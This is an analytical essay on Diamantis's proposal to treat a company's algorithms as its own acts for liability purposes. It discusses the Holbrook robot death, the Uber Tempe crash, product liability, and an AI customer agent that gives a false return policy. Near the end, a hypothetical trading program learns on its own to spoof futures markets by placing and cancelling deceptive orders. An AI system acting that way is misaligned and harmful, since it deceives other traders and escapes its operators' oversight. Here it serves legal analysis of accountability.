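# Diamantis's "Algorithms Acting Badly": making companies answer for their algorithms as they do for employees

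## Why might no one be liable when a company's algorithm causes harm?

*Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) is an article in the *George Washington Law Review* by Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa. It is about the harm that companies' software does to other people, such as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a lending program turns away minority applicants, or rival shops' pricing programs settle on the same high price. Diamantis argues that in many such cases the law can't hold any person or company liable. He calls this the algorithmic accountability gap, and he proposes to close it by treating an algorithm's conduct as the company's own act when the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. The proposal's drawbacks are justified only if the gap is real, and the two deaths he opens with are weaker evidence for it than he supposes.

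### How a company acts

For most crimes and many civil wrongs, the defendant must have done something injurious, such as driving over someone, and must have done it with intent, knowledge, recklessness or a similar mental state. Nobody needs a theory of what acting or thinking is to apply these requirements to a person. But a company has no body or brain, so lawmakers had to define what counts as a company acting or thinking, and according to Diamantis they took two shortcuts.

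The law treats a company as a person. The False Claims Act, for instance, makes "any person who" presents a fraudulent claim to the US government liable, and that covers companies as well as people. But courts also need a way to decide how a company presents a claim, or how it could know that the claim is false. Judges borrowed an old rule from the law of agency, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer"), which makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. It is the main form of vicarious liability, the liability of one person for a wrong done by another. Under this rule, what employees do and think on the job counts as what the company does and thinks. Employees therefore make up the "body corporate", Diamantis's term for whatever the law treats as the means by which a company acts.

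Two conditions limit the rule, but not by much. The employee must act within the scope of employment, which can include acts that disobey orders. The employee must also intend to benefit the employer, though American courts accept this even if the benefit was only a secondary motive or never materialized. Many scholars therefore think the rule is far too broad, but Diamantis thinks it is too narrow in one respect, because it covers only human beings.

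Often a company can be held liable for harm involving its algorithm because of what its people did. Diamantis cites an example from a 2017 speech by Andrew Finch, then a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice. Retailers selling posters on Amazon Marketplace had agreed to stop undercutting each other. One programmed its software to find the lowest price among sellers outside the agreement and go just below it. Another programmed its software to match the first retailer's price. After that, the scheme ran largely automatically, with occasional spot checks. Prosecutors had no trouble with the case. Staff had designed the programs to collude, so the software was their tool, as a car is a reckless driver's, and the collusion was their own act. Executives faced charges, and respondeat superior attributed the staff's act to the companies.

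Diamantis thinks this reasoning fails for machine learning. Programmers set a goal, run the program on test cases and tell it each time whether it has met the goal; the program adjusts itself until it performs well. The result is often too complicated for anyone to read, and it can behave in ways that nobody intended or could have predicted. An algorithm built like this, he writes, can misbehave "even if every human involved is fully innocent." If no employee did wrong, there is no employee misconduct to attribute to the company. He adds that a company that would have to answer for a human loan officer's misconduct may escape liability by automating the job, which gives it a reason to automate even where automation is otherwise a bad idea.

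Diamantis offers fairly thin support for his claim about innocent programmers. He cites a law firm's briefing and a law review article on data mining, both for the point that well-meant choices can produce biased results. These sources show that harm can happen without human fault, but not how much algorithmic harm happens this way. His own cases bear on that question.

### Two deaths

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. According to Diamantis, in July 2015 an assembly robot bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area where it should not have been and crushed her head. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan gives a more detailed and rather different account in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021).

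The assembly line had six zones separated by retractable walls. Anyone entering a zone was supposed to press a button at its door, which stopped the robots inside and raised the walls. On the day of the accident, a robot had jammed while reaching from one zone into the next. Both sides agreed that Holbrook most likely shut down the first zone and then climbed over the lowered wall into the second, which was still running. The sensors there would register a slot as empty if a part shifted by four millimetres, and this seems to have happened after she moved the jammed robot. A robot from a third zone came in to place a new part and killed her. Within hours, the line was reprogrammed so that opening any door stopped all of it.

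The robots in that account followed ordinary industrial programming, not an algorithm that had learned its own behavior. The disputed feature, stopping one zone instead of the whole line, was a choice engineers had made and could quickly reverse.

The legal trouble had other causes too. The trade magazine Food Manufacturing reported that regulators fined the employer $7,000 over a safety violation. American workers' compensation law generally protects employers from injury suits by their own staff, and Holbrook's widower, William, sued only the makers and installers of the equipment, as FindLaw noted. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved. In September 2021, two months after Diamantis's article came out, Judge Hala Jarbou dismissed Flex-N-Gate, the auto parts company that had ordered the line. She also dismissed the negligence claim against Prodomax,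 which had designed and built the line, because the programming counted as a product and Michigan's product liability statute, which caps damages, displaces ordinary negligence claims. She let the product liability claims against Prodomax continue. Prodomax had argued that nobody could foresee a worker climbing the wall, but Jarbou replied that Prodomax had put the walls there to prevent exactly that. Law360's running list of news on the suit, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, ends with this ruling. Diamantis had written in a summary for an Oxford law blog, *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, that the suit "was dismissed", but the product liability claims against Prodomax were still pending after the ruling.

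Elaine Herzberg's death is closer to Diamantis's theme. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck her as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Diamantis writes that no legally responsible natural person was driving. He mentions in a footnote that a human monitor sat in the car, and he says that people in that job predictably lose attention.

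Prosecutors did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, about ten months before the article appeared (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber. The company settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil court ruled on Uber's role.

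A natural person was therefore criminally responsible, and Diamantis's claim holds only in a narrow sense: Vasquez's crime was failing to watch the road, and nobody was steering. That nobody was steering still matters because the Arizona offence that Diamantis thinks Uber arguably committed requires someone to drive "in reckless disregard for the safety of persons." If no employee drove, a court cannot use respondeat superior to attribute driving to Uber, however reckless its managers were.

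Human fault contributed to the harm in this case. The federal crash investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), examined a driving system that Uber had developed and installed itself. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but could not consistently classify her or predict her path. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver to step in. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' files that Uber's engineers had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its backup drivers among the contributing causes.

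### Making the algorithm a person

Algorithms cannot be defendants, and Diamantis rejects some scholars' proposal that legislatures change this by making them legal persons. The change would require rewriting much of existing law, which he does not expect a gridlocked Congress to do. He also doubts that algorithms meet the conditions for being a person. A court could not punish an algorithm, because it has no body to jail and no money to pay a fine. Finally, legal rights tend to follow legal duties. The judges who first treated companies as persons did not foresee that companies would win rights to political speech and religious exemptions, sometimes at the expense of human beings, and he sees no reason to expect fewer surprises from algorithms.

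The worry about rights is the strongest of these objections. The one about money is weaker, because a legislature that can make an AI a legal person can also require it to carry insurance. American law has not adopted the idea since, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI.

### Product liability

Product liability is a more serious alternative, and it is already law. A maker or seller answers for harm that a defective product causes, and the injured person does not have to identify an employee who did wrong. Diamantis gives four reasons why this does not go far enough, even though it seems to avoid the problem of finding an act. Some of those reasons have held up better over time than others.

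Much of the software that hurts people, Diamantis says, is not a product, because nobody distributes it. A bank writes a lending program for its own use, and a hedge fund does the same with a trading program. He is still largely right about this, and Uber's driving system, a prototype in the company's own test car, is a good example. For software that does reach customers, the law has begun to change. When he wrote, American courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product, since the usual definition covers tangible things. Jarbou's ruling did treat it as one. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), a law firm's note, calls the ruling a possible outlier, and the defence lawyers Alexander and Stegmaier think it was the first of its kind. They also point out that, oddly, it was the defendants who wanted the programming to be a product, because they sought the protection of Michigan's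 statute. That statute's definition is unusually broad and includes "any and all component parts", so the ruling is a weak precedent for other states. A federal judge in Florida went further in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had used the company's chatbot app. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. That was an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, and it too concerned software offered to the public.

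His second reason is that generally only users and consumers can sue, which would leave out pedestrians like Herzberg. This was already out of date when he wrote it. His main authority is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of judge-made law, which left open whether bystanders could sue and noted that courts had turned them away. He also cites a 1988 Oklahoma case. But California's Supreme Court let bystanders sue in 1969, and many other states followed. The institute's replacement, the Restatement (Third) of 1998, covers "harm to persons or property caused by the defect" and doesn't require the injured person to be a user. Even the 1965 text supports him less than he suggests on Holbrook, because its commentary counts a buyer's employee who is repairing the product as a user. Pedestrians' suits now reach juries without much difficulty. Shook (2026),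 a defence firm, describes a federal trial in Washington State over a truck that hit a man walking across a truck stop. The plaintiffs argued that the truck should have had automatic braking for pedestrians, but lost because the jury put none of the fault on the manufacturer.

That verdict also bears on a third complaint, that product liability is too strict and will hold back useful technology. In theory a maker is liable however careful it was, but in many states a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. This test is close to ordinary negligence. William Holbrook made this kind of argument when he claimed that opening one door should have stopped the whole line.

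The fourth reason is the strongest. Product liability leads only to damages, never to a conviction, and Diamantis thinks the worst cases call for the public condemnation that only criminal law expresses. Prosecutors can bring a general charge such as homicide against a manufacturer, as Indiana did against Ford over the Pinto car (Ford was acquitted in 1980). But they must then prove a culpable act and mental state, which again means relying on respondeat superior.

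European law is about to go well beyond American law. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Any injured individual can claim, including a bystander, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. This removes most of Diamantis's first two objections for deaths and injuries in Europe. It does little for his other examples, because the directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. The rejected loan applicant and the overcharged shopper would get nothing.

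### Whether people ever drop out

Both deaths raise the objection that people choose the data, the goal, the tests and the time of release, and if they choose badly, the injured can sue the company for negligence. A plaintiff need not identify the one engineer at fault if the company's testing or supervision was plainly careless. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the Tempe crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at Uber (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019).

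Diamantis anticipates part of this. He says the programmers often work for someone other than the company using the algorithm. Harm may come from the way one company's code, a second company's use of it and a third company's hardware interact, even if nobody made a mistake. Large teams write the code, and each line may be necessary for the harm but not sufficient. He also expects human involvement to keep shrinking, and he has been right, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI labs. He does not deny that victims can plead negligence, but he objects that it forces them to argue indirectly. Holbrook's husband could not simply say that one of the defendants had killed his wife, and had to search for some earlier careless act that led indirectly to her death.

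But a detour is a much smaller problem than a gap in the law. When a company's staff cut corners and someone is physically injured, American law already offers a claim, though an expensive and uncertain one. The reply is stronger where several companies share a system, where the harm is financial or discriminatory, or where a prosecutor must prove an act by the company itself.

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, accepts the objection's premise that humans are instrumental in every step of making an AI system, from selecting data to tuning it after release, but still finds that victims often go without a remedy. Plaintiffs struggle to prove their case when the system is opaque, and contracts shift liability from developers to their customers. She is especially critical of relying on a "human in the loop", a person assigned to supervise the system and step in when it fails. This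 person often cannot understand the system well enough to correct it, and may take blame that belongs to its makers. Vasquez, who was put on probation while Uber faced no charge, fits this description well, although she was inattentive. Tschider would move liability to the people outside the loop who design, test and govern the system. Diamantis would attribute the harmful act to the company without first asking which of those people erred, and would require the company's fault to be proved separately.

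## When does an algorithm's conduct count as the company's own act?

Before a court can say that a company did what its algorithm did, it needs a way to tell whose algorithm it was. For employees, respondeat superior treats an act as the employer's if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant to benefit the employer. Diamantis can't apply these two conditions directly to software, because a program has no job and no intentions. But he sees them as rough signs of two more basic facts, that the employer controls the employee and that it benefits from the employee's work. A company can also control an algorithm and benefit from what it does.

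Diamantis compares the present with the growth of large-scale employment more than a century ago. Workers sometimes injured people in ways their employers couldn't predict. Victims could sue the workers, but few workers could pay, and it was often hard to identify the one responsible. Suits against individual workers also failed to address company practices that had encouraged the harm. Judges solved these problems by making employers liable too.

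### Control

Control matters because it lets a company prevent harm. An employer can train, monitor and fire its staff, and it knows better than any court which precautions are worth their cost. But when somebody else suffers the injury, the employer has little reason to pay for precautions unless it is liable. Diamantis thinks the same holds for software. A company can't guarantee that a program built by machine learning will obey the law, any more than it can for its staff, but it can choose the training data with care, test for longer before release, audit the program afterwards and send out updates. It can also switch the program off, as Microsoft did with Tay, a chatbot that posted racist tweets.

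Under what he calls the control-based account, an algorithm's conduct is the company's act when the company had substantial power to prevent the injury. One company may design an algorithm, another own it, a third use it, a fourth own the hardware and a fifth monitor and update it, so no single role reliably shows who could have prevented the harm. Diamantis wants courts to look directly at four powers:

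- designing the algorithm in the first place
- shutting it down
- modifying it
- overriding its decisions

A company can hold a power indirectly, if it has the legal or economic influence to make another company act. No single power is decisive. The more of these powers a company has, the more control it has, and several companies may each have enough control for the algorithm's conduct to count as their own act.

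Diamantis thinks a test based on control alone would hold companies responsible for too much. A social media company, for example, designed its platform and can modify it, take it down or override anything on it. If the company supervises the platform responsibly and a user still infringes copyright or steals someone's identity, he argues, holding the company automatically responsible would be unfair. Some or all of the fault may lie with the user, and innocent shareholders and employees would bear the cost. He also worries about harming innovation, and partly credits the success of American social media to the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users publish.

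This argument is in tension with the rest of Diamantis's proposal. Whether the company supervised the platform responsibly is a question about fault, which he leaves to a separate inquiry. A court could find that the platform's conduct was the company's act and still find the company blameless. He makes this same point later, when he defends his final test against the charge that it is too broad, and it would work just as well as a defense of the control-based account.

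### Benefit

Benefit matters because it would be unfair for an employer to keep the profits from its staff's work while outsiders paid for the accidents. Diamantis applies the same idea to the people behind the company. When a company pays damages, the money ultimately comes from its shareholders, employees and creditors, few of whom could have prevented the harm. He thinks this is fair because they also share in the company's successes, though he concedes that the argument works best for shareholders. He notes that the employees who get big bonuses in good years probably also have the safest jobs in bad years.

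On a benefits-based account, an algorithm's conduct is the company's act when the company claims substantial benefits from what the algorithm produces. Diamantis argues that this test would also reach too far. If benefit alone were enough, an innocent business that used Google's search engine would have to answer when Google misused personal data. He has no data on companies that use the search engine, so he relies on figures for individuals. Estimates of what Google makes from each user run from $10.09 to $359, while some economists think the average user values internet search at $17,500.

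Diamantis adds that Alphabet, Google's owner, would escape liability, but that doesn't follow. The account requires a substantial benefit, not the largest share of it, and even ten dollars from each of Google's users adds up to a substantial sum. The figures show that a test based on benefit alone would cover too many companies, but not that it would exclude the right one.

### Both together

Under Diamantis's beneficial-control account, an algorithm's conduct counts as the company's own act only if the company has substantial control of the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. A business that uses Google's search engine benefits from it but has no control over it, so Google's conduct is not the business's act. In his Oxford blog summary, Diamantis explains that liability would be unfair if the company never purported to benefit from the algorithm, and unproductive if it lacked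 the control to fix it. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) uses the same two criteria to define algorithms that the law should treat as employees. The 2021 article treats the algorithm more like the company's hand than like an employee.

Diamantis finds Uber an easy case. Uber designed, monitored and modified its driving system, and could shut it down, as it did after the crash. The backup driver could also override it. Monitoring is not among his four powers, so he doesn't seem to mean the list as complete. He says there is "no question" that Uber also benefited, but the car was a test vehicle and the benefit lay largely in a product Uber hoped to have one day, so the finding holds only if expected benefits count. They do under respondeat superior, and Diamantis elsewhere writes of a company that "seeks to benefit" from its algorithm. On his test, Uber itself drove into Elaine Herzberg,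 and the remaining question is whether it did so culpably.

Ventra Ionia, the manufacturer that employed Wanda Holbrook, is a harder case. It benefited from the robot but doesn't seem to have designed it, and Diamantis didn't know whether the company could modify, stop or override it. If it couldn't, her widower would have to sue the robot's designer or maker, or whichever company could monitor, update and stop the machine. If no company could do so, Diamantis would apply ordinary respondeat superior, because some employee of Ventra Ionia authorised the use of a robot without these safeguards, which was itself a wrongful act.

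According to the court's later account of the accident, there were stop buttons at the doors and the robots were reprogrammed within hours. Ventra Ionia therefore apparently had the power to shut the robots down, and perhaps to modify them, directly or through a contractor. A court might well conclude that Ventra Ionia killed Holbrook. That conclusion would mainly have helped a prosecutor, since workers' compensation law would probably have barred her widower's suit against her employer, including the fallback claim.

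### Benefit from what?

Diamantis measures benefit in two ways. For Uber and Ventra Ionia, he counts what the company gains from the algorithm's "productive activity" as a whole. By that measure the social media company benefits too, because running the platform is its business. He avoids this result by looking only at gains from the misuse and assuming that the company "is not also profiting from the illegal use". But if a court applied this second measure to Uber, Uber would escape liability, since it gained nothing from hitting a pedestrian. Companies rarely profit from accidents, so most physical injuries would fall outside the test.

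Using the broad measure everywhere, on the other hand, would mean that the benefit test adds little to the control test. Diamantis says that companies turn whatever they control to their profit. If so, nearly every algorithm that passes the control test will also pass the benefit test. His conclusion doesn't settle which measure to use, because it mentions benefit from both "the injurious conduct" and "the underlying algorithm" on the same page.

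US copyright law uses the narrow measure. According to the law firm Akerman, a company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to control someone else's infringement and gets a direct financial benefit from it. This test suits the platform example, where a user is the wrongdoer, but not Uber, where the algorithm itself did the driving.

Employment law suggests a way to keep both of his results. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Diamantis cites, excludes an employee's "independent course of conduct" from the scope of employment if the employee doesn't intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who runs someone over on the way to a customer is working for the employer, even though the employer gains nothing from the collision, but a driver on a private errand isn't. A court could likewise ask whether the algorithm was doing the company's business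 when it caused the harm. Uber's system was doing so, and so is a program that promotes an abusive post because it keeps people reading. A platform that only carries a fraudster's message is closer to the driver on a private errand. Diamantis doesn't draw this line, and without something like it a court would have to guess which measure to use.

### A customer service agent

Most companies that use AI today did not build it. Suppose a developer runs a language model on its own servers, and a furniture retailer, the deployer, pays to use it as a customer service agent. The agent tells a customer that she can return a sofa within ninety days, but the limit is thirty. She relies on the answer and loses her refund.

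This table shows roughly how the powers and benefits divide. The last column covers a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) so that anyone can run a copy.

| | Retailer | Developer, model on its servers | Developer, weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Wrote the agent's instructions and chose its documents | Trained the model | Trained the model |
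| Shut down | Can take the agent off its website | Can cut off the retailer's access | Cannot stop the retailer's copy |
| Modify | Can change the instructions and documents | Can retrain or update the model | Cannot change the retailer's copy |
| Override | Can have staff check and correct answers | Can filter answers, but may not know the retailer's policy | Cannot intervene |
| Benefit | Saves on staff and may win sales | Earns fees | Earns no fee from this use |

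The retailer has all four powers in some form, and it benefits, so the agent's statement is the retailer's own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a deployer that can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably satisfies the control test for vicarious liability. The retailer would probably pass even the narrow benefit test, because the false promise may have helped to sell the sofa.

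It is less clear whether the statement is also the developer's act. The developer has several powers and collects fees, but Diamantis defines control as substantial power to prevent the injury, and whether the developer had that power depends on what went wrong. If the retailer gave the agent an outdated returns policy, the developer could hardly have prevented the mistake except by cutting the retailer off. If the model invented the ninety days, better training might have helped. The retailer is an obvious defendant either way, but to bring in the developer, the customer may have to investigate the cause of the error, which is the kind of search Diamantis wanted to spare Holbrook's widower.

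A developer that publishes its model's weights keeps only the power of design, which Diamantis says is not enough to settle the matter, and earns nothing directly from the retailer's use. The retailer gains the power to retrain its copy and would probably answer alone for the agent's conduct. If the retailer rents computers to run the model, the company that owns them can also shut the agent down, but that is only one power too. This outcome fits the test but does not fully serve its purpose. Some harms are easiest to prevent during training, yet the test reduces the developer's exposure to liability when it publishes its weights and gives up later chances to fix them.

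*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether an employer has the control that respondeat superior requires when an AI system acts autonomously and perhaps unforeseeably. Diamantis has a good answer, because none of his four powers depends on predicting what the algorithm will do, and employers can't fully predict their staff either. Agency law supports him too. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that courts need to find only that a principal was able to control its agent, not that it did so. The doubt is stronger for the power to override. A retailer whose agent is holding thousands of conversations at once can't realistically correct each answer before a customer reads it, though it can still restrict the topics or switch the agent off.

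### Dividing liability among several companies

Diamantis presents his account as one way to apportion liability among the many companies connected with an algorithm. It identifies which companies acted, but not how much each should pay. He notes that product liability cases also often involve several defendants, so courts could borrow the rules they use there.

Existing law on employers offers only limited help. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign blame for harm by generative AI, points out that if an AI system counts as the deployer's employee, the deployer takes on all of the system's share of the fault. That rule is simple when there is one employer, but it doesn't cover cases where a retailer and a developer both control the system.

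Other writers would split liability. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's view that developers and users should share it because neither has complete control. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) proposes holding everyone who develops, deploys or uses a technology responsible in proportion to their role. But a court would then have to measure each party's contribution, and *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argues that it may be impossible to separate what the user contributed from what the system did.

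Chan (2022), in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, proposes treating the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer of a medical AI system as a single enterprise, liable without proof of fault. Chan argues that this would make it easier for patients to recover damages and give all three a strong reason to take care. Applied to the sofa, the theory would let the customer recover damages without finding out whether the fault lay in the document or the model. But a careful company may have to pay for a careless one's mistake. The theory also seems better suited to a hospital, where a few parties work together on the same patient, than to a developer with thousands of customers it barely knows. It is an even worse fit for a developer that has given its model away. Diamantis would reject the theory anyway, because he wants to keep the fault requirement.

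### Is control necessary?

Diamantis's two criteria rest on a reading of respondeat superior that not everyone shares. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Vicarious liability*, write that the modern doctrine doesn't require control. They say the prevailing justification is enterprise risk, the idea that a business creates risks and brings benefits, so it should pay when one of those risks turns into harm.

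American law gives Diamantis some support. The Restatement passage he relies on covers conduct "subject to the employer's control", but it also covers any work the employer assigned, whether or not the employer could control how the employee did it. An employer must generally have some authority over people for them to count as its employees, but control matters much less when deciding whether a particular act falls within that relationship. Diamantis requires more than the Restatement does when he ties control to the power to prevent the injury.

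Enterprise risk could also handle his search engine example without a control requirement. Google's misuse of personal data is a risk of Google's business, not of the businesses that look things up on it. But dropping the requirement would create a problem for him, because a company that can't fix an algorithm can do little to make it safer except not use it.

Glavaničová and Pascucci would hold the manufacturer of an AI system vicariously liable, and they offer two versions of this rule. The first fits easily into current law but covers fewer cases than the second, which requires legal change. The second version replaces the scope of employment with the purpose for which the manufacturer designed the machine, and it grants the machine enough agency to count as the party that acted. Diamantis doesn't have to grant the machine any agency, because on his account only the company acts. A manufacturer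 rule would also place liability mainly on the developer, while his test places it mainly on the retailer in the sofa example. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis later set out criteria for any model of vicarious liability for algorithms, including good outcomes and realistic prospects of adoption, and concluded that most available models fail them.

### Vagueness and cost

Diamantis admits that his test would be expensive to use, because the parties would have to gather evidence about who could do what to the algorithm and who made money from it. He also accepts that nobody could be sure in advance how much control or benefit counts as "substantial". He replies that the law often has to choose between precise rules, which are predictable but give wrong results in cases they don't fit, and flexible standards, which follow the law's aims more closely but are less certain and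 cost more to apply. American law already uses vague standards for companies, such as the requirement that their accounting controls give "reasonable assurances" against foreign bribery.

Diamantis considers several simpler rules. Keeping present law would leave the accountability gap open. He thinks strict liability would discourage innovation, and a court would still have to decide which company the algorithm belonged to. A third option is to name one or two decisive powers and set a dollar threshold for benefit. He thinks companies would quickly get around this rule by dividing powers and revenue among themselves while keeping effective control.

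The point about evasion is persuasive and explains why he counts indirect power. A company that hands the off switch to a subsidiary that must follow its orders still has power over it. But vagueness also weakens the incentive the test is meant to create. A developer that can't tell whether it controls its customers' agents may take too few precautions, or may refuse useful customers to be safe. A middle course would be to presume that a company acts through any system it deploys to deal with the public, and to keep the full inquiry for developers and other suppliers. The retailer could then expect its system's conduct to count as its own, and the customer could sue without first proving who held which power.

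### Algorithms that nobody controls

The test assumes that a company controls and benefits from every significant algorithm. Diamantis accepts that algorithms may one day form and run themselves under no one's control and for no one's benefit, and the test would then be of little help. He leaves that problem to the future, when even legal personhood for algorithms might seem less far-fetched.

Diamantis doesn't discuss a company that creates an algorithm and then deliberately gives up control of it. The company would still have one of the four powers, because it designed the algorithm, but it could no longer stop, modify or override it. Diamantis might answer that companies seldom give up control of anything profitable, but developers do publish model weights, and a company could buy assets and then release a trading program that nobody can shut down and that is likely to push up their price.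 A court could close this loophole by giving more weight to the power of design when the designer chose to give up the other three.

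## How can a company be at fault for what its algorithm did?

Even if a court finds that a company did what its algorithm did, a plaintiff or prosecutor usually still has to prove that the company was at fault. Respondeat superior settles both questions, because it attributes an employee's thoughts as well as acts to the company. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis extends the reasoning behind the rule to algorithms for acts only, and leaves fault to another theory. He had already separated the two questions in *The Body Corporate* (2020), an article on what it means for a company to act.

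### Why the 2021 article stops at acts

Diamantis thinks an employee's mind is a poor guide to a company's fault. Sometimes it makes the company seem more at fault than it is. If a rogue employee deliberately gets around a sound compliance program, the company is as liable as one that had no program. He considers this unfair, and also wasteful because it pushes companies to spend more on compliance than the precautions are worth.

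Judging a company by an employee's mind can also understate the company's fault. A large company can divide a task among its staff so that each of them is innocent, even though their combined actions amount to misconduct. A federal appeals court addressed part of this problem in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. It held that if one employee knows one part of a reporting requirement and others know the rest, the bank knows all of it. Few courts elsewhere have adopted this idea.

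Other scholars have proposed better measures of fault, and Diamantis says his test for acts could work with any of them. William Laufer would ask what mental state an average company of similar size and structure would have had when doing the same thing in the same circumstances. Pamela Bucy would convict a company only if its ethos encouraged the crime.

Keeping fault separate also avoids strict liability. If the algorithm's act alone made the company liable, the company would have to pay for every injury, however careful it had been. Diamantis says lawmakers already balanced innovation against compensation when they required fault, and he wants to keep that balance.

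This works well when the algorithm acts and a human being is at fault. If Uber's managers were reckless about their test cars, a court could attribute the driving to Uber under Diamantis's test and the recklessness to Uber under ordinary respondeat superior. But the test is not enough when nobody at the company had the required mental state. In a 2019 blog post, *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, he points out that liability often depends on a purpose to discriminate, knowledge of inside information or an agreement to fix prices. He also insists that algorithms have no minds, so proving that the company acted through one would not establish the mental state.

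### Inferring intent from conduct

Diamantis had already proposed a way around this in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), which argues that courts must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems. He draws on the extended mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that a person's mind includes anything that helps enough with thinking, even if outside the skull, such as a rolodex or a calculator. He would similarly count a company's algorithms as part of its mind.

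In the blog post, Diamantis proposes a rule that a company using algorithms to do employees' jobs should count as having the same mental state as a company that behaves the same way through employees. He had argued earlier that courts should work out a company's mental state from its conduct. Bradley (2016), reviewing that earlier work in *Corporate Intent and Corporate Crime*, called the argument elegant in its simplicity.

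The extended mind thesis explains knowledge better than intent. A rolodex stores facts and a calculator does sums, but neither has purposes of its own, so counting them as part of someone's mind gives that person no new purposes. The argument that a company can intend something none of its staff intended has to rest on the comparison with employees, which doesn't need the thesis.

Even for knowledge, the idea needs limits. Suppose a bank's advisers store the details of a planned takeover on a server, and the bank's traders, who can't open the file, happen to buy shares in the target. Banks build such barriers so that their traders can trade without inside information. If a bank counted as knowing everything on its servers, the barrier would be pointless. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to measure corporate knowledge by how easily and reliably a company's systems can retrieve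 a piece of information. It also proposes measures of recklessness and willful blindness. Without a measure of willful blindness, a company could reduce what it counts as knowing just by keeping its records in a mess.

### A trading program that learns to manipulate prices

Suppose a hedge fund trains a program to make as much money as it can by trading futures. The program learns to offer a few contracts for sale slightly above the market price, and then place much larger orders to buy, which make other traders think that demand is rising. They accept its offer, and it cancels the large orders before anyone can fill them. Nobody at the fund asked for this or noticed it.

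The trick is called spoofing, and American law defines it as placing an order intending to cancel it before it is executed. The example is plausible. Diamantis cites a 2015 paper by Enrique Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, who modeled market manipulation as something a program could learn through trial and error.

Existing law can handle cases where a person wants the program to spoof. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, who had hired a programmer to automate his spoofing. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones, and the programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. The hedge fund's prosecutor would have similar figures but no person who wanted the program to spoof.

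Under the 2021 test, the fund placed and canceled the orders, because it controlled the program and took the profits. But respondeat superior can't attribute intent to the fund, because no employee had any. The 2020 approach is to consider what a court would conclude if human traders at the fund had done the same thing. If they had placed thousands of large orders and canceled nearly all of them just after selling on the other side, a jury would readily infer that they had never meant to trade on those orders. The fund therefore counts as having intended to cancel them, and a prosecutor could win a conviction.

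When the traders are human, the pattern is evidence of what they were thinking, and they can try to rebut it with another explanation. For example, market makers, the firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, also cancel most of their orders as prices move. But there may be no thought behind the program's pattern. The court would then be deciding that a certain pattern counts as intent, and the fund would need to know what could count against that finding.

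One answer would be for the fund or the prosecutor to test the program in a simulated market where other traders ignore large orders. If the program stops placing large orders, they served to move the price. If it keeps placing and canceling them at the same rate, they probably had some other function. Diamantis's rule doesn't mention such a test, but the test would give the fund a fair chance to defend itself without anyone having to settle whether programs have minds.

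The rule is also hard to apply where people and software behave differently. Diamantis's example is a lender whose program approves mortgages in a way that disadvantages one racial group but may have a business justification. A human loan officer with the same record might be prejudiced, or might be applying a formula in good faith. Because the record fits both explanations, comparing the program to an employee doesn't show which one to choose.

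### Treating the algorithm as an employee

*Employed Algorithms*, the later article in the *Duke Law Journal*, instead proposes that a company answer for harm done by an "employed algorithm" as it would for harm done by an employee. Diamantis uses the term for an algorithm that meets the tests of control and benefit. Courts could apply the rules they already have for employees.

The hedge fund's program is an employed algorithm because the fund controls it and profits from it. A human trader who behaved the same way would be guilty of spoofing, and respondeat superior would make the fund guilty too. The fund is also liable under the 2020 approach, but that approach is based on the conduct of the company as a whole, whereas the Duke approach attributes one digital employee's wrong to the company.

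The difference matters if the fund splits the work between two programs. Suppose one places large orders to protect the fund against losses and cancels them when the risk has passed. The other, trained separately, learns to sell whenever large buy orders push up the price. Together they produce much the same pattern as before, but a human doing either job might be innocent. If so, ordinary respondeat superior has no wrongdoing to attribute to the fund, while an approach that looks at the whole company's pattern of conduct could still find intent.

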